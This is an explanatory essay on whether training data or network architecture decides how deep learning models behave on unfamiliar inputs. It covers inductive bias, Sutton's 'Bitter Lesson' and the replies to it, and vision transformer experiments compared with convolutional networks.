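# Data versus architecture in deep learning: what determines how models behave beyond their training data

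## What the question asks and how it can be tested

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights or parameters. It takes in numbers that represent an image, a text or some other input, and returns numbers that represent a label, a next word or an action. Engineers set the weights by training the network. A program runs it on many examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts to reduce the error. Deep learning means using neural networks with many layers, and today's chatbots and image generators use it.

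A trained network will eventually receive inputs unlike its training examples. How it responds depends on those examples, the network's design, a few other choices and luck. Researchers have long disagreed about how much each matters, and Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" is the best-known statement of one side.

The training distribution is the source of the training examples, including how often each kind occurs. The objective is what the network is trained to do, such as predict the next word of a text, and the loss measures how far it falls short. For a language model, the loss is usually the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. The optimiser is the procedure that changes the weights to lower the loss. In deep learning this is nearly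 always some version of stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples to find a direction that lowers the loss and moves the weights a short step in that direction. The random seed determines the random parts of training, mainly the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples.

A network's architecture is its structure, which its designers fix before training. A convolutional network passes small filters across an image, using the same weights at every position. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, updates each element of a sequence with information from the others and computes from their content how much to take from each. A state-space model processes a sequence in order and keeps a fixed-size summary of what came before.

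### Why the examples cannot settle everything

Suppose a model has three training examples, in which the inputs 0, 1 and 2 have the answers 0, 1 and 2. The straight line *y* = *x* fits them perfectly. So does the curve *y* = *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2), because the added term is zero at all three inputs. At *x* = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. At *x* = 10 they give 10 and 730. A fourth example at a new input would rule out at least one of the two, but there would always be other curves that fit all four examples and give different answers at other inputs.

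A learner that returns a single function must therefore choose it on some basis other than fit. Inductive bias is whatever makes the learner prefer one function over another when both fit the training data equally well. The idea goes back to Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins).

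Some bias is unavoidable, as the "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s showed formally. When every input is labeled yes or no, half of the possible labelings that match the training examples assign yes to a given unseen input, and half assign no. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that every learner therefore averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples over all such problems. Learning works in practice because real problems are a small and orderly subset of the possible ones, and a learner does well if its bias suits that subset.

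In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) distinguishes hard biases, which rule out some functions, from soft biases, which allow every function but favour some. His standard example of a hard bias is the convolutional network. It can be made from a fully connected network by removing the long-range connections and forcing the rest to share weights across positions, so it must treat each patch of an image in the same way.

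His example of a soft bias uses polynomials, with a penalty that grows with the power of *x*. Suppose the penalty is 2 times the square of the coefficient on *x*, 4 times the square of the one on *x*², and 8 times the square of the one on *x*³. The line above then has a penalty of 2, and the curve, which multiplies out to *x*³ − 3*x*² + 3*x*, has a penalty of 62. Both have zero error on the three examples, so the lower penalty favors the line. The advantage of a soft bias is that more data could still overturn that choice.

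The optimiser and the seed can also determine which of several equally well-fitting solutions a model learns. Suppose a model predicts *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* from two inputs *a* and *b*, and its only training example has *a* = *b* = 1 and the answer 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount because both inputs are 1. From a start at (0, 0) it ends at (1, 1), and from a start at (1, −1) it ends at (2, 0). On the new input *a* = 1, *b* = 0, the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 2, though the data, the architecture and the optimiser were identical. In larger linear models with more weights than examples, stochastic gradient descent from a suitable start provably reaches the fitting solution with the smallest weights. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, treat this result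 as the textbook case of an unintended bias.

In large networks, such tie-breaking decides a great deal. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard image dataset with random ones. Popular networks still fitted the random labels almost perfectly. With the true labels, the same networks fitted the training images and also did well on new ones. So the architecture had not excluded functions that fit the training images but fail on new ones, and something else must have steered training towards useful functions when the labels were true.

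Many researchers think simplicity bias guides how networks behave beyond their training data. This bias is a tendency to settle on simple functions even when more complex ones fit equally well. Goldblum and colleagues measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. They found that the language model GPT-3 gave far higher probability to number sequences that a short formula can generate, and that GPT networks with random weights favoured such sequences even before training. They also rearranged tabular data on advertising clicks and airline delays into image form and gave it to convolutional networks designed for vision. The networks generalised on this data too, which suggests that part of their bias has little to do with images.

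How much this explains is open to doubt. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no known theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function to its accuracy on new data, and that a function which is short in one programming language may be long in another. Calling a network's preference "simple" therefore assumes that the preference suits the world, which is what needed explaining. Simplicity can also mislead. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, "green background" is a simpler rule than anything about the shape of a cow. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compressing the data. They predict that a learner keeps to a simple shortcut until there are enough examples that a more complex rule compresses them better, even counting the rule's own length. Networks they trained on a partly artificial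 benchmark went through the predicted sequence of solutions. The same bias can therefore produce a shortcut or a sound rule, depending on the amount of data.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

In the cow example, the shortcut works on new photographs from the same source, with the same grassy fields, which are in-distribution. It fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach, which is out-of-distribution (OOD). Developers usually test a network on examples held back from the training set, but such a test cannot show which of the two rules the network learned. Classical learning theory does not help either, because it assumes that training examples and new examples come from the same distribution.

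"Out-of-distribution" covers several situations, and results for one may not hold for another. Natural distribution shifts arise in the world, such as when images come from other photographers, are drawings instead of photographs, or show objects from odd angles. Computer-made shifts are changes that a program makes to existing images, such as adding noise, blur or artificial fog. Benchmarks often use computer-made shifts because they are easy to produce in any quantity. However, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) notes in its review of earlier experiments that a network that withstands these shifts may still fail on natural ones.

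Another kind of test uses new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a network trained on red circles and blue squares may be given a red square, with the task unchanged. *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation* (2023) sets up such a test with natural text, splitting it so that the test sentences combine words in ways that the training sentences did not. However, according to the survey *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), researchers mostly test this ability on wholly artificial data, and very few had checked whether the results carry over to natural language. A failure on an artificial grammar is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary text than it may seem.

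### What "determines" can mean

Two published models usually differ in data, architecture, size and training procedure, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. To test one factor, such as the dataset, an experimenter can intervene by changing it, keeping the others the same, and training again from scratch. If behaviour changes by more than it does between random seeds, the factor made a difference.

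It is hard to say what share of the behaviour is due to each factor, as an invented example shows. Suppose an experimenter trains each of two architectures on each of two datasets to recognise animals, then tests all four networks on sketches. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| | Photographs only | Photographs and many sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40 | 80 |
| Transformer | 44 | 84 |

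Changing the dataset moves the result by 40 points, and changing the architecture moves it by 4. Analysis of variance, the usual statistical method, compares the squares of these effects (1,600 and 16) and attributes 99% of the variation to the data. If the second dataset instead contained only a handful of sketches, and the scores in the right-hand column were 42 and 46, the data effect would shrink to 2 points and its square to 4. The share attributed to data would then fall to 20%, although the architectures had not changed. The conclusion that data matter most therefore holds for the first pair of datasets but not for the second. The experimenter could also have reversed the first result by choosing a second architecture so crude that it barely recognises animals.

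Biologists know this problem from disputes over nature and nurture. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, pointed out that an analysis of variance is "local", meaning that its result depends on which genes and environments happen to occur in the population studied. If everyone in a population carries the same version of a gene, the population will show no variation due to that gene, however powerful its effects.

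Lewontin's second objection concerns causes that work together. If two men lay bricks, one can count the bricks each has laid. But if one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, Lewontin wrote, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick. Data and architecture can work together in the same way in the table. If the transformer scored 60 instead of 84 on the dataset with many sketches, it would be 4 points better than the other architecture with photographs only and 20 points worse with the sketches added. Which architecture is better, and by how much, would then depend on the dataset.

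Interventions are still useful, but each shows only how large an effect one change had when certain other things were held fixed. A claim that data matter more than architecture is therefore only as general as the range of datasets and architectures tested.

### Reaching a loss, and behaviour once there

Arguments about architecture often conflate how much training a design needs to reach a given loss with how the trained model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that one design reaches a loss of 3.0 after 10 billion words of training and another needs 30 billion. The first is more efficient, and it will end with the lower loss if both train on the same number of words. Once both have reached 3.0, they might behave alike on unfamiliar inputs, in which case the architecture changed only the amount of training needed. Or they might differ, because the two designs tend to learn different functions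 among those that fit the data about equally well.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) build an experiment around this distinction. As a model trains, they plot its loss on one body of text against its loss on another, or on a set of test questions, and the points form a curve. Faster training only moves a model along its curve sooner. They then change one factor and retrain. The factor has changed how loss on one dataset translates into loss on the other if the new models form a new curve, but not if they fall on the old one.

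Their comparison of Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, a state-space model, provides real figures like those in the invented table. After training on about 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, Llama and Mamba models with roughly 420 million parameters each had a loss of 2.90 on held-out text from that collection. On five sets of test questions, the average loss was 3.88 for Mamba and 4.04 for Llama. When trained on C4, a general collection of web text, both models had a loss of 3.17 on held-out C4 text, and the average loss on the questions was 4.75 for Mamba and 4.78 for Llama. Changing the training text changed the average loss on the questions by 0.74 to 0.87, while changing the architecture changed it by 0.03 to 0.16.

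Lewontin's warning applies here too. Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that the designs they compared represent the dominant ones in language modelling, so other architectures are unlikely to change the results much. That is reasonable for someone choosing among today's designs, but it does not show that architecture could not matter. They leave open whether someone could devise an architecture that fits the data well but follows a different curve.

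*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) also gives direct evidence that models with equal loss can behave differently. Liu and colleagues generated simplified text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could achieve. They trained networks until they came close to that loss, then tested how useful the networks were for other tasks. Performance on those tasks kept improving after the loss had stopped falling. Larger networks did better than smaller ones at almost the same loss, and ordinary training did better than a procedure designed to worsen performance on the other tasks without changing the loss. The architecture stayed the same when training continued and when the two procedures were compared, so those differences came from the training procedure. The effect was clearest near the lowest possible loss, which Liu and colleagues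 acknowledge was computationally hard to reach with real text on a large scale.

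## Up to 2019: Sutton's essay and the replies to it

Experiments that change one factor and retrain the model became common only recently. Before 2019, people who disagreed about what to build into an AI system argued mostly from the history of the field. They debated whether programmers should write what they know about a problem into the system or give it a general method and a lot of computing power, which is a slightly different question from data versus architecture.

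Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods had worked best in the long run, citing evidence from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

### Chess, Go, speech and vision

A chess program looks ahead by trying every legal move, then every reply, then every answer to each reply, until its time runs out. It scores the positions it has reached and picks the move that leads to the best score the opponent cannot prevent. With 30 legal moves at every turn, looking four turns ahead produces 810,000 positions, and looking six ahead produces 729 million.

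Many researchers therefore tried to use chess knowledge to avoid most of the search. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched on a massive scale instead. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who wrote notes on Sutton's essay, says Deep Blue used chips designed for chess and searched roughly 200 million positions a second at its peak. At that speed the six-turn search takes under four seconds. An eight-turn search would take 55 minutes, unless the program skipped unpromising moves.

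Computers took another 20 years to beat the best Go players. Go has more possible moves per turn than chess, and counting the stones does not show who is winning, so a program that stops its search partway has trouble scoring the position. Programs learned to score positions by playing against themselves many times and training a value function, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. Each finished game provides new evidence about the positions in it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) this way, starting from only the rules.

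The turning point in speech recognition was a competition sponsored in the 1970s by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Some entrants built their knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their programs. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states, such as the beginning, middle and end of each sound. The model has a probability for each step from one state to the next and for each acoustic measurement in each state. A program estimates these probabilities from recordings, then finds the most likely chain of states for a new recording. The statistical approach won, and deep learning later went further in the same direction, using less human knowledge and more computation.

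Early vision programs searched images for edges or for simple solid shapes. Later ones used SIFT, a hand-designed method for describing small patches of an image so that a program can recognize them after an object has turned or come closer. Convolutional networks replaced such methods with filters they learn from images.

### The argument of the essay

Sutton summarizes this history in four observations. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and it pleases the researcher. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search and learning.

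Sutton's explanation is that the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, while researchers tend to plan as if the computing power available to them will stay the same. Suppose hand-written rules improve a program as much as eight times the computing power would, and the price of computing halves every two years. After six years, a program without the rules can match the first program's original performance on the same budget. However, the first program can use the cheaper computing too, and it would keep its lead if the rules did no harm.

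The argument therefore depends on the claim that built-in knowledge eventually hinders progress. Sutton reasons that time spent on hand-written knowledge is not spent on general methods, and that such knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale. He accepts that the two approaches need not conflict in principle, but says they tend to in practice.

He concludes that researchers should prefer methods that keep improving as computation grows, and that search and learning are the two that seem to do so without limit. He also argues that they should stop trying to write down the contents of minds, which are too complex for that, and build in only methods that let a system discover those contents for itself. He would leave out, for example, simple ways of thinking about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries.

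Sutton says very little about data. He mentions "huge training sets" once, in the passage on speech, and does not discuss what should be in them. He also does not directly discuss how systems behave on inputs unlike their training examples. He notes, without objecting, that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. This is in some tension with his advice against building in symmetries, because convolution treats every position in an image alike, which is itself a symmetry of space.

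One way to reconcile the two is to treat convolution as a leftover that would eventually disappear. *The Bitter Lesson six years on* recounts that vision transformers have since dropped most of it, with the help of more than 300 million training images. According to *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson*, the vision researcher Vincent Sitzmann expects learned representations to replace even the standard geometry of camera positions.

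Later accounts added data to Sutton's lesson. *Recasting Continual Learning as Sequence Modeling* (2023) credits him with the view that methods using more "computation and data" win in the long run, and *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) describes the theme of his essay as simply collecting more data. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) suggests that the popular slogan "Scale Is All You Need" may also have come from a misreading.

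### From computation to data

The engineer James Betker later claimed outright that a model's dataset determines its behaviour. Reaching a claim like that from Sutton's essay requires four more assumptions: that more computation requires more collected data, that built-in knowledge really did lose in the historical cases, that "built-in knowledge" means the same thing as "architecture", and that whatever works best on familiar inputs also determines what happens on unfamiliar ones.

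Speech and language systems do need more data. With a fixed collection of text, a developer can use extra computation only to train a larger network or to go over the same text again, and both eventually stop helping. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) makes this objection using OpenAI's measurements on large language models, in which data and computation both had to grow about tenfold for each equal drop in loss.

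In chess and Go, though, AlphaZero used computation to generate its own training games from rules that people supplied. The assumption therefore fails in the two cases that open Sutton's essay. Even where it holds, it shows only that a model needs a lot of data, not how differently the model would behave with other data or another architecture.

Nielsen points out that Deep Blue had a great deal of built-in knowledge. The program scored positions with roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on expert knowledge of chess. One rule gave a rook about half the usual credit for an open line when a pawn stood in the way but was in a position to capture. Deep Blue's developers considered this rule critical in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen therefore counts Deep Blue as a hybrid of search and expertise. He guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would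 have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997.

AlphaZero supports Sutton, since it reached a higher level without the chess expertise. But hardware, search methods and scoring all changed in the two decades between the programs, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of removing chess knowledge. Nielsen also complains that Sutton's word "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, which gives little guidance to someone choosing a method now. Sutton has since called the pattern "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next 70 years, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (September 2025).

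The weakest of the four assumptions is that architecture was what lost. Hidden Markov models and convolutional networks are architectures too, and people chose them because they suited the problem. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this point in *A Better Lesson*, within days of Sutton's essay. He wrote that people designed convolutional networks to handle objects appearing anywhere in a picture, and that making a network learn this would multiply the computation needed for training many times over.

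Suppose a layer turns an image of 100 by 100 pixels into a map of the same size. If every output value depends on every pixel through its own weight, the layer has 100 million weights. A convolutional layer that slides one 3-by-3 filter across the image has nine. Training still has to set those nine weights, but the design has already ruled out nearly all the functions the larger layer could compute.

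Sutton's advice is also about design. If some methods keep improving with more computation and others level off, a developer's choice of method matters a great deal. Sutton argues against architectures that contain a researcher's theory of the subject, which is a much narrower claim than that architectures hardly matter.

### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

In Sutton's four fields, success meant winning a game with fixed rules, or recognising speech and images, usually of the kind the system had trained on. His examples therefore provide little evidence about how systems handle unfamiliar inputs. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, addressed this point in a 2019 reply to Sutton, writing that "the trouble starts when we need to extrapolate" (quoted in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*). Welling's own work includes networks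 with built-in symmetries, according to the podcast TWIML.

Astronomy has a good example of what he had in mind. In 1705 Edmond Halley used Newton's law of gravity to predict the return of a comet. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) explains that there were few observations of the comet, and that its orbit took about twice as long as any Newton had known. Earlier models of the heavens needed separate settings for each body, so they would have been hard to apply to a new one. Newton's law worked because it has the same form for every body.

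The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich took a different view in a Twitter debate that the same paper discusses. He argued that no method really extrapolates, and that what looks like extrapolation is interpolation in a representation that makes the new case resemble the old ones. In Newton's theory, for example, a comet and a planet are both masses moving around the sun. If Dietterich is right, the question is whether neural networks can learn such a representation from data or someone has to build it in.

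The physicist Kyle Cranmer has argued for building knowledge into networks, at least in physics. In a comment that Nielsen quotes, he cited lattice field theory, which calculates how fields and particles behave on a grid of points in space and time. He wrote that some problems in the field are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but workable when the network has the right symmetries built in. Without them, learning seemed to take much more data and computation, perhaps exponentially more.

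In September 2025 Cranmer returned to the theme in "The Bittersweet Lesson". *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on networks that model the forces between atoms, summarises this and related replies. According to these replies, symmetries and conservation laws in physics are truths about the world, so a designer who builds them in is not guessing.

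Cranmer's comment about lattice field theory mainly concerns the amount of training needed. Building a symmetry into the architecture can also help with unfamiliar inputs, because the symmetry then holds everywhere, whereas a network that learned it from examples might break it on inputs far from those examples. Both arguments require someone to know the symmetry in advance and state it exactly. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, whom Nielsen also quotes, suggested that Sutton's lesson applies more in fields where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Those fields would include most of language and much of vision, since no one has an equation for what makes a photograph show a cat.

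*Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues that the Bitter Lesson applies only when conditions stay the same. The paper's example is a physician who refuses to let a model use the time of a patient's admission as a predictor. Admission time might predict outcomes well at one hospital because of how its wards schedule their staff, but mislead at another. According to the paper, no amount of data can teach a model the physician's causal knowledge. That is too strong as a general rule, because records from many hospitals with different schedules could show that the pattern does not hold everywhere, although records from a single hospital could not, however many there were.

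Sutton's own remarks give little support to people who cite him for the power of data. "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well," he told Patel. When a problem has several solutions, he sees nothing in the training algorithm that favours the ones that carry over to new cases. Where networks do generalise well, he credits researchers who tried various designs and kept what worked.

This is overstated as a description of gradient descent, which does favour some solutions over others. In linear models, for example, it tends towards small weights. But these preferences may not suit the new cases, and trial and error is one way for researchers to find designs where they do.

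### Knowledge that enters through the data

Brooks had another objection, which has become more important since language models arrived. He described a network for self-driving cars that classified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People do not make this mistake, he wrote, because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network had not learned this from tens of millions of images, since the color a camera records has a complicated relationship to the object's actual color.

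Brooks argued that trying to fix the problem with a better training set would still rely on human knowledge, because people would have to use what they know to choose and label the images. In his view, this builds in knowledge just as much as adding a processing stage for color does, and he called it "sleight of hand" to pretend otherwise.

Brooks also complained that networks need vast numbers of examples where people need only a handful. That gap remains. *Headroom for AI development* compares a person with one of Microsoft's Phi language models, which trained on 10 trillion tokens, and estimates that the person learns from about 10,000 times less data. The news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, reports on researchers who are still trying to build systems that learn from little experience. Brooks's remaining objections, about money,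 energy and specialised chips, concern how long developers can keep adding computation and have little bearing on how a trained model behaves.

*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Anna Rogers, 2026) applies the point about hidden knowledge to large language models (LLMs). Rogers points out that Sutton wrote about the knowledge of researchers who build the systems and left out the knowledge of everyone who wrote the training text. In her fuller account on ICLR Blogposts, the blog of a machine-learning conference, she argues that larger models have made developers more dependent on human work, because only people can supply good text.

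Rogers thinks the comparison with chess and Go misled readers. Developers of a game program can generate as many games as they need, choose which positions to train on, and rely on information of uniform quality, whereas developers of language models have to use the text that people happened to write. A large sample of that text will cover the common patterns of a language almost automatically, but it will always miss many rare ones, and no one knows which. Rogers accepts that text written by a model can teach another model the form of a task, such as what a summary looks like, but the facts in the summary still have to come from people.

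Her argument is strongest for facts, customs and language, where people are the source of what the model has to learn. It is weaker where a computer can check the answer. As Patel mentioned in the interview, language models further trained with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof-checking program can reward a model for finding a proof that nobody has written down, much as the rules of Go can be used to reward a win.

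Rogers calls the knowledge in training text "handcrafted", but the word also covers rules that engineers write into a program. An engineer has to understand a chess rule to write it, whereas a developer can collect billions of web pages without understanding what is in them. Sutton's history is compatible with human knowledge having moved from the program into the training data. If that happened, the success of language models is some evidence that data matters, but poor evidence that AI systems can do without human knowledge.

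Sutton largely agrees that language models are an unclear case. He told Patel that they use massive computation, at least "up to the limits of the Internet", but also put in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, and would count that as another instance of the lesson. The lesson risks being unfalsifiable here, because one can credit computation if language models stay ahead and blame human knowledge if they fall behind. Sutton's prediction that they will fall behind is therefore more useful as a test than the lesson itself.

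Patel suggested a compromise in which a model first learns from human text and then improves through experience. Sutton answered that one could always have started with human knowledge, but that in practice this had always turned out badly. His explanation, which he admitted was speculative, was that researchers get locked into the approach they know. *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* (OpenMined) objects that human data save an enormous amount of computation, because a system that started from nothing would have to repeat the work evolution and culture did to produce what the data contain. Patel still held in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other.

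Sutton repeated his doubts in a lecture at MIT in May 2026, as The Tech reports in *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). The newspaper calls language models both an example and a counterexample of his lesson, and quotes him as saying that it remains to be seen whether an opposing approach will replace them. He then proposed his own architecture, called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An OaK agent would set itself smaller problems, learn ways of acting that solve them, and learn to predict the results of each. It would keep learning while in use, without a separate training phase.

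In this proposal, Sutton wants agents to learn from their own experience instead of human text, and he thinks this will take a new design, so he takes neither side in the dispute about data and architecture. He said that conventional deep learning can fail badly when training continues indefinitely, because networks forget what they learned earlier or lose the ability to learn anything new. Researchers have not yet solved this problem, and Sutton gave it as the main reason he had no large-scale example of OaK to show.

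## From 2020: image models with less built-in structure

Brooks had written that a network without convolution would need many times more computation to learn what convolution provides. In 2020 researchers at Google tested something close to this by training a transformer on images. The transformer needed more images than convolutional networks do, but not more computation.

### What convolution builds in

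A convolutional layer is a fully connected layer with two restrictions. Each output depends only on a small area of the image (locality), and outputs at different positions share the same weights. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) illustrate this with an image of two rows and three columns and a 2-by-2-pixel filter, which fits into the image in two places. A fully connected layer with two outputs would have 12 free weights, six for each output. In the convolutional layer, four of the 12 are fixed at zero because their pixels lie outside the filter. The other eight take only four different values because both outputs use the same filter. As a result, when an object moves within an image, the layer's output moves with it and otherwise stays the same, a property called translation equivariance.

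Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, removed most of this structure. Their vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and turns the 768 numbers in each patch (16 × 16 pixels in three colours) into a vector. It then adds a position embedding, a learned vector for the patch's location. Each layer computes three more vectors for every patch: a query, a key and a value. It compares a patch's query with the keys of all the patches, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the values. Information can therefore pass between any two patches from the first layer onwards.

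The network still has some built-in structure, because it cuts the image into square patches and processes every patch with the same weights. But its position embeddings start with no information about which patches are neighbours, so it has to learn the layout of an image from examples.

It did learn much of that layout. After training, nearby patches had similar embeddings, and so did patches in the same row or column. Parts of the early layers combined information mainly from nearby patches, much as convolution does, while other parts drew on most of the image. Supplying each patch's row and column did not improve accuracy. In a test with five labelled images per category, the model scored 64.0% with that information and 64.2% when given only each patch's position in a single sequence.

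### Where the transformer overtakes

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained their networks on three collections of labelled images. ImageNet, the standard benchmark, has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. ImageNet-21k has 14 million images, and JFT-300M, which is private to Google, has about 300 million. The team then fine-tuned each network on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet photographs held back from training. Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, had already done the same with a very large ResNet, the standard kind of convolutional network at the time. Accuracy here means the percentage of correct answers.

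| Pretraining images | Large ResNet | ViT-Base | ViT-Large | ViT-Huge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 81.3 | 77.9 | 76.5 | – |
| 14 million | 85.4 | 84.0 | 85.2 | 85.1 |
| 300 million | 87.5 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 88.0 |

With 1.3 million images, the ResNet is ahead by more than three points, and the larger of the two transformers does worse than the smaller. With 14 million, the best transformer has almost caught up, and with 300 million, ViT-Huge is ahead. The ResNet has an advantage in this table because its test images have a higher resolution. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues raised the resolution for the transformers too and averaged the weights over the course of fine-tuning, ViT-Large reached 87.8% and ViT-Huge 88.6% after pretraining on the 300 million images.

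The three collections differ in their categories and labels as well as in size, so the table alone cannot show that size caused the change. A second experiment therefore used random subsets of JFT-300M with the same training settings. A small ViT did much worse than a ResNet requiring similar computation when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million or more. A larger ViT and ResNet showed the same reversal.

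The transformers also needed between a quarter and a half as much computation as the ResNets to reach the same average accuracy on five sets of images after pretraining on JFT-300M. This goes against Brooks's expectation, but it holds only for developers who already have hundreds of millions of labelled images. The transformers' lead can also depend on the labels used for testing. ImageNet's original labels contain errors and name only one object per picture, and a group that included three of the ViT researchers has published a cleaned-up set. On the original labels, one ViT-Large scored 86.3% and a ResNet that had used about 30% less computation scored 85.0%. On the cleaned-up labels, the ResNet scored 89.7% and the ViT-Large scored 89.4%.

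Dosovitskiy and colleagues also built hybrids, in which a ResNet processes the image before a transformer does. The hybrids beat the pure transformers when both used small amounts of computation. At the largest amount tried for both, a hybrid and a ViT-Large each scored 87.12% with nearly the same computation.

### How a prior stands in for data

The assumptions a model has before training are often called a prior. Suppose an eye just below an ear is a useful sign of a cat. A convolutional network that learns this pattern in one part of an image can detect it in every other part. A vision transformer has 182 pairs of patches in which one patch is directly above the other, but it starts with no information that these pairs share the same arrangement. It has to learn this from images with cats in many different positions. Convolution therefore reduces the number of examples needed, but this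 advantage matters less when the training set already has cats in every part of the image.

The same effect appears in simple statistics. Suppose a program estimates how often a coin lands heads, starting from a value of 50% that counts as much as 100 tosses. After 100 real tosses the starting value makes up half of the estimate, and after 10,000 it makes up 1%. If the coin is fair, the starting value helps a lot at first and hardly at all later. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the estimate will average 55% after 100 tosses and 59.9% after 10,000. The error shrinks as data accumulate, whereas a program that could only answer 50% would stay 10 points off however many tosses it saw.

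This last case suggests how a transformer might overtake a convolutional network, not just catch up with it. In Wilson's terms, convolution is a hard bias, and if useful patterns sometimes connect distant parts of an image, a layer that processes only small areas will handle them badly. A hard bias has no such disadvantage where its assumption is exactly true, as with the rotation symmetry of molecules. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that as the data grew, the ResNets stopped improving sooner than the transformers, and concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

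The results show convincingly that the transformer's disadvantage shrinks as data grow. They are weaker evidence that convolution itself limited the ResNets, because the ResNets differed from the transformers in many other ways.

### Getting the same information from 1.3 million images

Any information about images that the transformer lacked could come from sources other than more images. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) kept ViT-Base's architecture and trained it on ImageNet alone. Their version, DeiT, reached 83.1% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for the original at the same resolution.

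Most of the changes were forms of augmentation, meaning random alterations to the images during training. The program distorted images, erased parts of them, blended two images and their labels, or pasted a piece of one image into another. When Touvron and colleagues removed the blending and pasting, accuracy at the lower resolution they used for pretraining fell from 81.8% to 75.8%. Replacing the optimiser with plain stochastic gradient descent had a similar effect, lowering accuracy from 81.8% to 74.5%.

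Augmentation can partly replace convolution. Training a network on the same cat at several places in the frame, always labeled "cat", can teach it that position does not affect the label. The designer still has to know which changes leave the label correct, so augmentation clearly illustrates Brooks's point that human knowledge can enter through the training set.

Touvron and colleagues also used distillation, in which a student network learns from the predictions of a teacher network. Half of the loss measured how well the student matched the true label, and half how well it matched the label predicted by the teacher. The student reached 81.9% accuracy with a transformer teacher that was 81.8% accurate, and 82.7% with a convolutional teacher that was 81.7% accurate. Since the teachers were about equally accurate, Touvron and colleagues think the extra gain probably came from the convolutional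 network's inductive bias, which the student acquired through distillation.

The best student, which had a stronger convolutional teacher and trained for longer, reached 85.2%, compared with 84.2% for ViT-Base with 300 million images. The teacher had trained on the same 1.3 million ImageNet photographs as the student, so this gain did not come from additional images. An assumption built into one network's architecture can therefore reach another network as data, in the form of labels.

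### Removing still more structure

*MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) introduced an image model that uses neither convolution nor attention. Like ViT, it cuts the image into patches. It then alternates between two small multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of fully connected layers. One MLP combines the numbers within each patch, and the other combines the values of a single feature across all the patches. Unlike in attention, the weights that combine values across patches do not depend on the image's content.

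The Mixer again needed more data. After training on ImageNet alone, the large version was 4.4 points behind ViT-Large. The gap shrank to 1.6 points with 14 million images and 0.8 with 300 million.

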